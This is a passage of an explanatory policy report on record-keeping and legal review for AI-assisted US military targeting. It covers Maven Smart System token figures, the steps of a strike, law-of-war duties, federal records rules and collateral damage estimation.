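# Audit Trails and Legal Review for High-Volume AI Use in Military Operations

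## What does "billions a day" count, and where does AI enter a strike?

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what took each step, when, and using what information. Banks keep audit trails for payments, and hospitals keep them for prescriptions. Armed forces keep similar records for strikes, normally including intelligence reports, a forecast of civilian harm, legal advice and a commander's approval. AI systems now do part of the work behind those documents. They summarize reports, label objects in satellite images and propose which aircraft should attack, and they produce more output than any staff could read. An investigator who later asks why a building was on a target list may therefore need records that the older paperwork did not need to include.

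Most of the public evidence about scale comes from the United States. Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Pentagon officials credit much of this pace to the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that US commands use to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. They have also released figures for its use. News reports most often repeat the figure of 20 billion a day, which counts tokens, not questions, and comes from a single day.

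### Tokens, exchanges and agents

A token is the unit of text that an AI language model reads or writes. It may be a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and averages about three-quarters of an English word. In Ask Sage, an AI tool the US Army uses, one token is about 3.7 characters, according to the WIRED reporting in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens*.

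Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* estimates that in civilian use, a single exchange with a chatbot (one prompt and its answer) can take several hundred tokens. A user who attaches a long document uses far more, because the document's tokens count too.

An agentic workflow is a task in which the AI system takes many steps on its own. It might search a database, read the results, write a draft, check the draft against a second source and start again. At each step the model typically rereads much of what came before, and those tokens are counted again. A one-sentence request can therefore use hundreds of thousands of tokens.

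The 20 billion figure comes from a Pentagon spokesperson, who told Breaking Defense that daily usage of Maven reached about that level "at one point" during the campaign. The article's subheading turned this into "20 billion tokens a day." In July, WIRED wrote that the Defense Department had used some 20 billion tokens per day during the 38-day operation. Taken literally, that would be 760 billion tokens over the campaign, but the Pentagon has published no such total.

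Two other figures are daily rates, and both are much lower. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, citing 894 million tokens a day in agentic workflows at a conference in May. In a court statement the following month, Stanley put usage by Maven users on the top-secret network at nearly 2 billion tokens a day. Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, reports that Stanley equated this to about 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages. Each rate covers only part of the traffic, and the two may overlap, so it isn't meaningful to add them together or divide either by 20 billion.

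How much work 20 billion tokens represents depends almost entirely on the assumed size of a task. The table starts from the 500-token exchange. The document row uses Stanley's ratio of 250 words to a page, the heavy-user row uses Breaking Defense's figure for someone who writes code with AI all day, and the last row is an illustration.

| If every token went on… | Tokens each | Number in 20 billion |
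|---|---|---|
| Short exchanges | 500 | 40 million |
| Questions that each require reading a 100-page document | about 33,000 | about 600,000 |
| Full days of work by a heavy user | 250,000 | 80,000 |
| Long agentic tasks | 1 million | 20,000 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is large for anyone who has to review this activity. Forty million short exchanges would mean that a person asked something 40 million times and presumably looked at each answer. Twenty thousand agentic tasks would mean far fewer requests, each followed by a long chain of intermediate steps that probably nobody read.

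There are some hints that agents account for much of the peak. The spokesperson said that peak daily token usage had risen 4,425 percent, which implies an earlier peak of around 440 million if the new one was 20 billion. Over the same campaign, month-to-month usage of Maven rose 38 percent on unclassified networks and 89 percent on classified ones. If "usage" there means people or sessions (the spokesperson's definition is not public), then token usage grew many times faster than the number of people or sessions. The number of account holders also suggests that agents were involved. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who counted about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. To reach 20 billion tokens by hand, most of them would have had to use AI as heavily as full-time programmers on the same day.

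The official growth rates warrant some caution, however. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that the AI tools had over 50,000 users, that the number of users had quadrupled, and that the tools' daily data consumption had grown eightfold. Stanley gave no baseline for either multiple, and a fourfold rise to that level is hard to reconcile with 50,000 users in January.

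The Pentagon has also not published how much of the traffic concerned targeting, and it declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the Iran campaign. Without that breakdown, dividing tokens by targets is pointless. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so the peak works out at nearly 60 million tokens per target, but only if people used Maven solely for targeting that day.

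Many people used Maven for work other than targeting. During the war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data specialists on its operations floor, where they built roughly 33 applications in Maven in two weeks. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes one that summarized State Department cables for the command's political adviser. Another produced the commander's morning summary of movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people several hours. By September the Pentagon was extending Maven to readiness, supply chain and budget data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A tool that reads hundreds of pages of cables every day will use a large number of tokens even though it plays no part in targeting.

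### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 with a narrower purpose, which was to flag what mattered in drone video from Iraq and Afghanistan because the Pentagon had more footage than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public description of the present system. It draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents.

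Maven Smart System is a map-based interface that displays data from many sources. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources in 2024 and has reportedly added more since. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for objects of interest and draw a yellow box around each candidate. A person can then confirm or reject the label. In public demonstrations, the user selects a detected target and compares the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

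Language models came later, and Klare dates the merger of Maven with Claude, Anthropic's model, to late 2024. According to CSIS, language models let analysts ask questions in plain English and help them interpret an adversary's intent, develop possible courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Staff can also build their own AI assistants inside the platform.

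The gains in speed appear to be real. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS adds that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment, but it offers much less evidence about rigor and judgment than about speed. Its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often the labels are wrong or how often a reviewer catches the mistake.

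The split between computer vision and language models also affects how to read the token figures. A conventional object detector takes in pixels and produces labels, so it would not ordinarily show up in a count of tokens. The billions therefore probably leave out much of the AI that has been used in targeting the longest, and they include a great deal of work unrelated to targeting.

### A strike, step by step

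Suppose that US forces are looking for a mobile missile launcher. They start with intelligence from satellite passes, drone video, radar returns, intercepted calls and older reports about the area. At this stage, AI can combine the feeds, translate intercepts and condense reports. An error here can go uncorrected through every later step. For example, a preliminary US assessment of the strike on a school in Minab pointed to intelligence maps that still showed the site as military.

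In the next step, identification, a computer-vision model may mark a truck-sized object as a probable launcher, and an analyst decides whether to accept the label. Staff then decide whether the object belongs on a target list and how urgent it is. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with a language model to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

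Planners then choose a weapon, unit, approach and time. Maven can propose and rank the options. Planners also prepare a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set procedure to forecast the civilian harm the attack may cause. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, includes these estimates among the targeting tasks that AI tools support or perform.

Before approval comes target review, the check that the proposed target and method are lawful and within orders. Commanders can draw here on the advice of a judge advocate, a military lawyer. Three rules of the law of war carry most of the weight:

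- Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

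AI may also be used in legal review. The Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, refers to reports that the Pentagon uses AI in Iran to evaluate whether an attack is legal. That could mean anything from looking up a rule to drafting the legal opinion, and those uses would require very different records.

A commander approves the attack, and the order can go out through Maven. After the strike, drones and satellites capture images of the site for damage assessment, and AI can help compare them with earlier images or summarize the reports. Klare adds that the system can review those reports and produce new target lists within minutes. An error in one strike's assessment can therefore affect the next strike. For example, if the assessment lists a destroyed launcher as intact, the same site can end up back on a target list.

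RUSI notes that the degree of automation varies by task, and that it remains unclear how much human oversight these functions have in Iran.

### What officials say about AI's part

Public statements by officials do not settle where AI enters a strike, and two from June 2026 seem to conflict. In the sworn court statement, Stanley wrote that the military has Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, running in Maven to support "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment." Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience at the Hudson Institute that target lists are still developed "independent of AI," according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. He said a group of specialists selects the targets and AI then helps with timing, including the weather, the position of friendly forces, and the best moment to strike "a target that someone else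 has selected."

The two statements can both be true. Picking the hour and the aircraft for a target that people chose is a form of support to targeting. Michael may also have meant lists that staff prepare well before an operation, rather than launchers that appear during it. But "independent of AI" is hard to reconcile with Klare's account of lists that the software generates and ranks. If an analyst builds a list by hand from objects that a computer-vision model found and labeled, AI has already shaped the list.

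Other current and former officers describe something in between. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make smarter decisions faster. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. That pace fits the opening of the war better than the campaign as a whole, since US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours at the start.

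Stanley's court statement is the most specific of these sources, but Stanley wrote it to support a legal motion and had every reason to stress how much the military needs Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over the power supply for its data centers. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened AI work that supports military operations. The Debrief quotes the statement's central sentence, which credits "MSS frontier workflows" with enabling US forces to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours and calls this a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. Stanley did not explain what Grok did in those workflows. The Debrief's summary, that the chatbot fired the missiles, goes well beyond the sentence it quotes.

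It is not clear which model was in use. CSIS, writing after the war had begun, reported that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to then, and that nobody outside knew which other models would follow. If that is right, Grok can have played little part in the first 96 hours. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Michael had said by September that all Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that its users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok. If the model version behind each answer were logged, someone with access to the log could resolve the question in minutes.

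It has also become harder for outsiders to trace who is responsible for the program. Stanley's office, formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office, is now called the Super Intelligence Office, and its website lists only Stanley and a deputy. In *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reports asking the Pentagon in November who directs the Maven program. Its spokespersons would not confirm a name.

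## What records does the law require?

No treaty expressly requires a military to log its targeting decisions. The main treaties on the conduct of war, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their first Additional Protocol of 1977, set out what attackers must check before a strike and what states must do about war crimes, but they let each military decide what to record.

States have accepted record-keeping in other parts of the law of war. The Third Geneva Convention requires them to run a bureau that keeps information on prisoners of war, and a 1996 protocol requires them to record where they lay mines. The closest requirement to a targeting log is in a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which the United States joined in 2009. Its parties must, as far as practicable, record and retain information on the explosive munitions they use. A voluntary annex suggests recording the areas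 targeted and the type and approximate number of munitions, which helps clearance teams find unexploded bombs. A state could fully comply with the protocol without recording why it chose those areas or whether software had suggested them.

The case for keeping targeting records therefore rests on other duties, which a military may be unable to perform, or to prove it performed, without records. Some of these duties are binding law, some are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and some are only good practice.

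### Precautions, command and war crimes

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take precautions, such as verifying the target. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

An officer could do all of this without writing anything down, but if a dispute arises later, the officer's memory may be the only evidence that anyone checked. Many states interpret "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances at the time, so a reviewer also needs to know how long the staff had, which sensors they could use and what they had already found.

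Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by their forces, to suppress them where necessary and to report them to the competent authorities. Under Article 86, a superior can also be responsible for failing to act on information that should have revealed a breach. In the Čelebići case (2001), which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that it is enough for such information to have been available to the superior, even if the superior never read it.

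That ruling could have awkward results for AI logs, which automatically record what an AI system was asked, what it was given, what it answered and which version answered. Suppose a log at a commander's headquarters shows a model repeatedly labeling buses as missile launchers, but nobody opens the log. A prosecutor could argue that the commander had the information. A defense lawyer would reply that a log with millions of entries is not information in any useful sense. No court is publicly known to have decided the question.

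The Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people alleged to have committed "grave breaches," such as the willful killing of protected persons, and to bring them before a court. Under the Fourth Convention, protected persons are mainly civilians in an enemy's hands, such as detainees or people under occupation, so the term usually excludes residents of a city under air attack. The Protocol covers many of the attacks this leaves out by adding certain attacks on civilians to the list of grave breaches.

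The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and neither did Iran. Customary law binds them instead. It consists of the rules that states follow because they believe they are legally required to. A study of these rules by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the Geneva Conventions, includes proportionality, precautions, and a duty on states to investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces and, if appropriate, to prosecute. The European Court of Human Rights treated all of these as custom in a 2021 judgment, which the ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces at length.

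The United States has criticized the study's method and does not accept every rule in it, but it accepts the duties that matter most here. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, affirms the duties to take feasible precautions to verify targets and to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

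Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom told the European Court that the law of war deliberately contains no general duty to investigate every death in armed conflict. They said the duty arises only in certain circumstances, such as when a war crime is suspected. That is probably right, but suspicion may not arise until weeks after a strike, and a military that starts saving records only then may already have lost the evidence it needs.

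### The Rendulic case and the AI summary

Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by what turned out to be true. The best-known source for this approach is the 1948 acquittal of the German general Lothar Rendulic on one of several charges. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records the acquittal.

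Rendulic commanded an army in Lapland when Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944. His troops retreated into northern Norway, removed most of the population of Finnmark province and destroyed its housing, bridges, ports and communication lines. Rendulic expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not follow to the extent he had feared. Prosecutors charged him with wanton destruction of property.

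The American judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but they acquitted him because they felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time." They noted that he knew the Soviets had ships and several land routes, and that cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. They also cited gun emplacements and foxholes, still visible in Finnmark, as physical evidence that the army had expected an attack.

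A commander who approves air strikes from a headquarters hundreds of miles away leaves no foxholes or similar physical evidence of what they believed. The best evidence is whatever was on the screen, if someone saved it.

Rendulic's judges asked whether he had acted within the limits of honest judgment. Later courts have been more demanding. In the Galić case (2003), which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the information available, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Even the 1948 judgment limited ignorance as a defense. In ruling on another defendant, Wilhelm List, the judges held that a general could not deny knowledge of reports sent to his headquarters, and had to demand fuller ones if those reports were plainly inadequate. Those reports concerned reprisal killings in occupied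 territory, so the ruling applies to targeting intelligence only by analogy.

For example, a commander might approve a strike on a building after reading a one-paragraph AI summary of 40 intelligence reports. The summary might describe the building as a barracks but omit that, according to the most recent report, a school has moved in.

If a model summarizes 40 reports for a commander and leaves out one about a school, an investigator needs both the summary as the commander saw it and the reports that went into it. An investigator who has only the reports may wrongly conclude that the commander knew about the school. If the military keeps only the summary, the commander looks blameless and the investigator can't see that a report was left out. Running the reports through the model again won't establish what the commander saw, because the model may produce a different summary, particularly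 if the vendor has updated it.

Whether it was reasonable to rely on the summary is a separate question that requires more evidence. That evidence includes whether anyone had warned the staff that the tool sometimes dropped important details, whether the staff had time to open the latest report, and whether anyone opened it. A log could help the commander's case by showing that a careful officer had no reason to doubt the summary, or hurt it by showing that the report had been available with one click for six hours.

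The wording of the US standard makes this harder. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary published at West Point, notes that the Manual still does not use the word "reasonably" to qualify the information available to an attacker. Read literally, "available" could cover everything in a system that draws on more than 179 data sources. The Pentagon probably does not intend that, since under the Manual, decisions are also judged by good faith and the circumstances at the time. A companion Lieber Institute commentary adds that the Manual stresses commanders' freedom to decide and act as quickly as necessary. But as it becomes easier to search all the sources in seconds, it becomes harder to argue that a report among them was unavailable.

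Commanders have always relied on summaries by junior officers, and no court has required armies to keep every draft. But investigators can interview a junior officer, which they can't do with an AI model. The case of a German air strike in Afghanistan shows how much that matters.

### Kunduz and the duty to investigate

On September 3, 2009, insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River. The insurgents got villagers to help siphon off the fuel. The German commander of a nearby NATO base, whom the European Court calls Colonel K., had aerial video of the scene and an informant who repeatedly reported that only insurgents were present. The American pilots suggested a low pass over the tankers to disperse the people around them. Colonel K. refused and ordered them to bomb. The strike, at 1:49 a.m. on September 4, killed Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12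 and 8, among others. Nobody has established the death toll, and reports range from 14 to 142.

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation in April 2010 after concluding that Colonel K. had believed there were no civilians at the site. Hanan complained to the European Court that the investigation had been ineffective. The Court agreed with him that Germany had a duty to investigate, but found unanimously that Germany had met that duty.

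The Court has long required investigations into killings to be capable of establishing the facts, determining whether the force was justified and identifying those responsible. Where necessary, they must examine how the operation was planned and controlled as well as the actions of the person who used force. If AI helped to plan a strike, the investigation would presumably have to cover its contribution. Investigators must take reasonable steps to secure evidence, act promptly and be independent of the people involved. The Court also expects some public scrutiny but accepts that the material may be too sensitive to disclose in full.

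The German investigation fell short on independence because Colonel K. took part in some of the early interviews and visits, which the Court said he should not have done. This did not make the investigation ineffective, largely because investigators had immediately secured recordings of the radio traffic between the command center and the pilots, as well as the thermal images from the aircraft. Both supported Colonel K.'s account, and the Court twice described them as evidence that "could not be tampered with."

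The informant's reports were less well documented. They reached Colonel K. through Captain X., who had worked with the interpreter on duty and was the only other person present when the information came in. The prosecutor questioned Captain X. and found no sign that he had passed the information on incorrectly.

If a language model had condensed the informant's calls, investigators would have had no officer like Captain X. to question about the summary. They could have asked the model to explain it, but the answer would have been newly generated text, not a record of how the model produced the summary that night. They would have needed the original calls and the original summary, secured as quickly as the radio recordings were.

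A German parliamentary commission found that Colonel K. had partly violated NATO's rules of engagement and that the strike should not have gone ahead. The prosecutor considered those violations irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful, because the rules of engagement were stricter than international law. A record that covers only the legal minimum might therefore lack the detail a military needs to enforce its own orders.

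The judgment does not bind the United States, which is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Its reach is uncertain even in Europe, because the Court took jurisdiction on the grounds that Germany had to investigate under international and domestic law and had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its troops in Afghanistan. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal advocacy group in Berlin, was disappointed with the outcome but called the ruling significant for military operations abroad because the Court had confirmed the duty to investigate (*European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility*, 2021).

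The most detailed advice on how to carry out such investigations is in the *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (IHL, international humanitarian law, is another name for the law of war). The ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a law institute, published these 16 guidelines in 2019 after a five-year project. They apply the principles of independence, impartiality, thoroughness and promptness to armed conflict, and transparency in a modified form. The guidelines start with recording information, before anyone has decided which incidents to investigate, and an AI log would have to exist at that stage. But they are good practice and not binding, so a military does not break the law by ignoring this part of them.

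### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's main policy on war crimes is Directive 2311.01. VanLandingham (2022), in *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, traces the policy to 1974, when the department responded to atrocities by US troops in Vietnam, including the My Lai massacre.

The directive requires military personnel to report "reportable incidents," broadly those in which credible information points to a possible violation of the law of war. A commander does not have to establish that a violation occurred before reporting an incident. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) describes investigating all such incidents thoroughly as department policy. The underlying legal duty is less strict. In *Brief Overview of the Law of War*, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, wrote that commanders have a duty to take appropriate measures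 to prevent violations, which "may include" investigation.

The directive was still in force when last checked in August. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list under the department's new name, then showed the version of July 2, 2020, with no changes. A June memo from the department, *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), also cites the directive as current, along with the department's instructions on civilian harm and on records management.

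The published definition of a reportable incident refers to credible information, which the department's June memo defines as information that a reasonable person would consider accurate enough for its intended use, given the source's reliability and whether other information supports or contradicts it. Bombing a school will usually produce credible information because survivors and journalists report it, but mislabeling a truck in an empty desert may not. The reporting system will therefore miss many AI errors unless someone looks for them in the logs, which the definition does not require.

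### Are prompts and answers federal records?

The Federal Records Act, which applies to the Pentagon, is the closest thing in domestic law to a duty to keep AI material. It requires federal agencies to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of their activities, including decisions and essential transactions. A document or file is a federal record if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and preserved it, or should preserve it, as evidence of what the agency did or for the information it contains.

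The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, said in a memo dated August 21, 2026, that using an AI tool does not in itself create a federal record, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts and answers are more likely to be records if staff relied on them for a decision, shared them with colleagues or saved them in an agency system for official use.

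None of the memo's examples involve military operations, so the table applies the memo's reasoning to a strike. The strike file is the collected documents behind one attack. The last column covers only the Federal Records Act, and a court order or another rule might require staff to keep the material longer.

| AI material | Likely status | When staff may delete it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that nobody acted on | Not a record | At any time |
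| A summary that staff saved in the strike file and relied on | Record | When the retention schedule for the strike file allows |
| The saved prompt and drafts behind that summary | Possibly an "intermediary" record | Possibly as soon as the final summary exists |
| A background log of everyone's AI use | Not a record merely because the system keeps it | At any time |
| Part of that log, after investigators have captured and used it | Record | When the retention schedule for the investigation file allows |
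| An unmodified commercial AI model | Not a record | At any time |

Intermediary records are those that staff use to create a later record, and agencies may destroy them once the later record exists. This rule makes sense for most office work, where few people need the rough notes behind a finished report. After a strike, it could let an agency destroy the notes an investigator needs to find out why the summary left out the school.

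Another category covers "transitory" records, which agencies need for less than 180 days and do not need for legal or financial obligations. Agencies may destroy these records once they no longer need them, without waiting 180 days.

The treatment of background logs is the most serious gap. A log becomes a record once an agency captures it and uses it to conduct an investigation, but until then staff may be free to delete it. The National Archives gives the example of a security department that pulls an employee's activity from an existing log because the employee is suspected of misusing agency resources. This requires the log to still exist when the suspicion arises, and after a strike it may already have been deleted.

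Where the log is stored can also matter. The National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" information that an outside platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains. To receive it, the agency would normally have to download it, or otherwise capture it in its own system, and use it for official purposes. Maven runs on military networks but uses software from Palantir and models from other companies. Whether the Pentagon holds Maven's logs therefore depends partly on contracts and system settings, which are mostly not public.

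Pentagon lawyers could make a good argument for keeping much more. Under the memo, agencies are to treat material as a record if they need it to meet their legal obligations, which include investigating suspected war crimes. On this view, the prompts and source documents behind a strike would be records from the start, even if nobody had alleged a crime. The argument's weakness is that no rule of international law expressly requires keeping this material, so the lawyers would have to infer the need for it from the duty to investigate.

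The Pentagon largely decides which of its AI materials are records, because each agency has the main responsibility for making that determination. In an example from the National Archives, an agency that uses AI to search its files for a freedom of information request may require staff to keep the prompts in the case file, in case it later has to explain the search in a sworn declaration. A military command could adopt the same rule for target files.

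## What do military lawyers review, and what goes into the strike file?

Military lawyers carry out two reviews that bear on an AI-assisted strike. Before a force fields a new weapon, they conduct a weapons review to determine whether troops could use it lawfully. Target review comes before each attack and covers the particular target and method. A bomb that has passed weapons review can still destroy a hospital, so the force needs both. Nearly everything in a strike file comes from target review.

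Three documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, give the fullest public account of target review. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) covers the whole targeting process, *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets the rules for evidence and approval, and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected sites and forecasts of civilian harm.

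All three documents are older than Maven's language models, and at least one is out of date. The collateral damage instruction described here dates from December 2015, but a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 version. Newer versions may require information about AI that these do not.

### A planned strike

Suppose planners want to destroy a warehouse that analysts believe holds missile fuel. A school stands 150 meters away. Because the planners know about the warehouse in advance, they have time for the full process, which US doctrine calls deliberate targeting. Its steps can overlap, and commands may adapt them.

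| Step | Who does it | What it leaves in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Target development | Intelligence and targeting analysts | An electronic target folder with descriptions, images and sources |
| Vetting (optional) | Intelligence agencies | Votes and comments on the evidence |
| Validation | The commander or a delegate, advised by a lawyer | A validation record and a place on a target list |
| Collateral damage estimate | A trained analyst | An estimate and any restrictions on the weapon |
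| Approval | The joint force commander | An approved target list, followed by a tasking order |
| Damage assessment | Assessment analysts | Reports on damage, weapon performance and civilian harm |

The target folder is a set of web pages linked to a national intelligence database. Analysts give the target, such as a warehouse, a unique number and write short statements about what it looks like, what it does, why it matters to the enemy and what the enemy would lose without it. They must also choose a confidence level for each statement, which defaults to "Truth Cannot Be Judged" if they forget.

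Analysts must document the sources they used, and anything that won't fit in the database, such as drone video or reports from troops, must go in the folder. The stated purpose is to keep a record of all the intelligence used to develop the target, so that other agencies can check it.

In vetting, intelligence agencies vote on whether the warehouse is what the folder describes, and the commander decides whether to attack it. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. An agency can concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. If an agency doesn't answer, the staff must not record that as an abstention and must tell whoever validates the target that the vote is missing. Agencies normally have ten working days to respond, or 48 hours if the request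 is urgent.

The two documents differ on how much commanders should use vetting. The target development instruction advises against skipping it and warns that doing so may significantly increase the commander's operational risk. The instruction does exempt units and equipment that are clearly military. The 2018 publication calls vetting optional and says it should not be universal, because the agencies need to save their limited time for the targets that analysts are most likely to misjudge. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, highlighted the instruction's bold-type warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions."

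Staff also check the no-strike list, which covers hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and other protected sites. The school near the warehouse should be on it. Listed sites can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for military purposes, but a senior commander or an authorized delegate has to approve the change in status before an attack.

The no-strike list protects only sites that somebody has identified correctly. Target lists and no-strike lists sit in the same database, so if that database still describes a school as a barracks, the school may be missing from the no-strike list and eligible for the target list. As a partial safeguard, the images used to estimate collateral damage before a strike should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if the commander grants a waiver. However, according to a footnote in the collateral damage instruction, this rule does not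 set a deadline for updating the intelligence database. An analyst could therefore use a recent photograph of a building alongside an old description of its use.

### The collateral damage estimate

The estimate starts with a radius that combines the weapon's likely delivery error with the distance over which its main effects are dangerous. Analysts draw the radius from the edge of the target, or sometimes from the aimpoint, and look for protected buildings or people inside this hazard area. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they move to the next of five levels.

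In a hypothetical example, a bomb with a hazard radius of 200 meters would put the school inside the hazard area. A delayed fuze, which lets the bomb explode inside the warehouse, could cut the radius to 100 meters and leave the school outside. The estimate would then be low, but only if the crew uses that fuze. Other ways to reduce the risk include moving the aimpoint, changing the direction of attack and using other buildings as a shield.

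The early levels use general data, and the later ones use more detail about the weapon and the surroundings. For levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a chance of less than 10 percent that an unprotected person standing in the open would be seriously injured. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and uses a threshold of less than 1 percent structural damage to nearby buildings.

At Level 5, the analyst uses population density tables and a factor for the weapon to estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. A "low" result at an earlier level means that the risk fell below a technical threshold, possibly without anyone counting the people nearby.

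According to the instruction, the method does not cover weapon malfunctions or people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also leaves out secondary explosions, which is a serious omission for a warehouse full of missile fuel.

The method also depends on someone else identifying the target correctly. When analysts know that a building has both military and civilian uses, they must count the civilians inside. But if the folder wrongly describes a clothing factory as a fuel store, the estimate could cover the neighbors and miss the workers. RUSI argues that if software automates proportionality assessments, the senior people responsible for the risk must understand how accurate the software is. For the estimate, this means knowing how reliable the target description is as well as how well the software calculates a blast radius.

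A low estimate does not by itself make a strike proportionate, and the 2018 publication says the decision cannot be based only on a numerical process. Targets that exceed the command's criteria for sensitive targets go to the secretary of defense or the president.

US doctrine once also gave commanders a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If a strike's expected civilian deaths exceeded it, the decision went to a higher level. The 2018 doctrine dropped the value. Defense Daily quotes Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch arguing that such a value forces a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon maintains that its estimation process is rigorous and routinely updated. The cut-off gave investigators a fixed figure to compare with a commander's decision.

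### Legal advice, approval and damage assessment

The judge advocate's advice leaves the least predictable record. The 2018 publication says that a lawyer must be immediately available and that commanders at all levels should consult one. Under the target development instruction, a legal adviser gives the person who validates the target a recommendation on the law of war and any restrictions the attack would need. Neither passage calls for a written opinion.

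The validation record lists the target's number, the forum that validated it, the date, the command and the person responsible. An investigator could learn from this who approved the warehouse as a target and when, but not what the lawyer had read or whether the lawyer had doubts. Some commands probably also keep minutes or legal memos, but these instructions largely leave that decision to them.

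Validation also happens twice, first for planning and then for attack. A target validated for attack joins a prioritized list that the joint force commander approves, changes or rejects. For this decision, staff condense each folder into a short target brief. This is one point at which an AI summary could leave out a report that is in the folder.

After approval, the command issues a tasking order to the unit that will attack. The unit plans the mission and has to keep checking that the target's identity and location still match the folder.

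Damage assessment after the strike covers physical damage, how well the weapon worked, civilian harm and whether to attack again. The 2018 publication describes software that reads the incoming reports and fills in the assessment forms. Once the command approves the results, they can automatically update the databases and, through those, the target folders. This saves work, but an investigator needs the folder as it stood before the attack.

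The Joint Chiefs' target development instruction calls the database "not a historical archive" and tells commands to delete target lists they no longer need, or export any they must keep. The Federal Records Act may require a command to save a copy, but someone has to do so before the entries change.

### When a target appears at short notice

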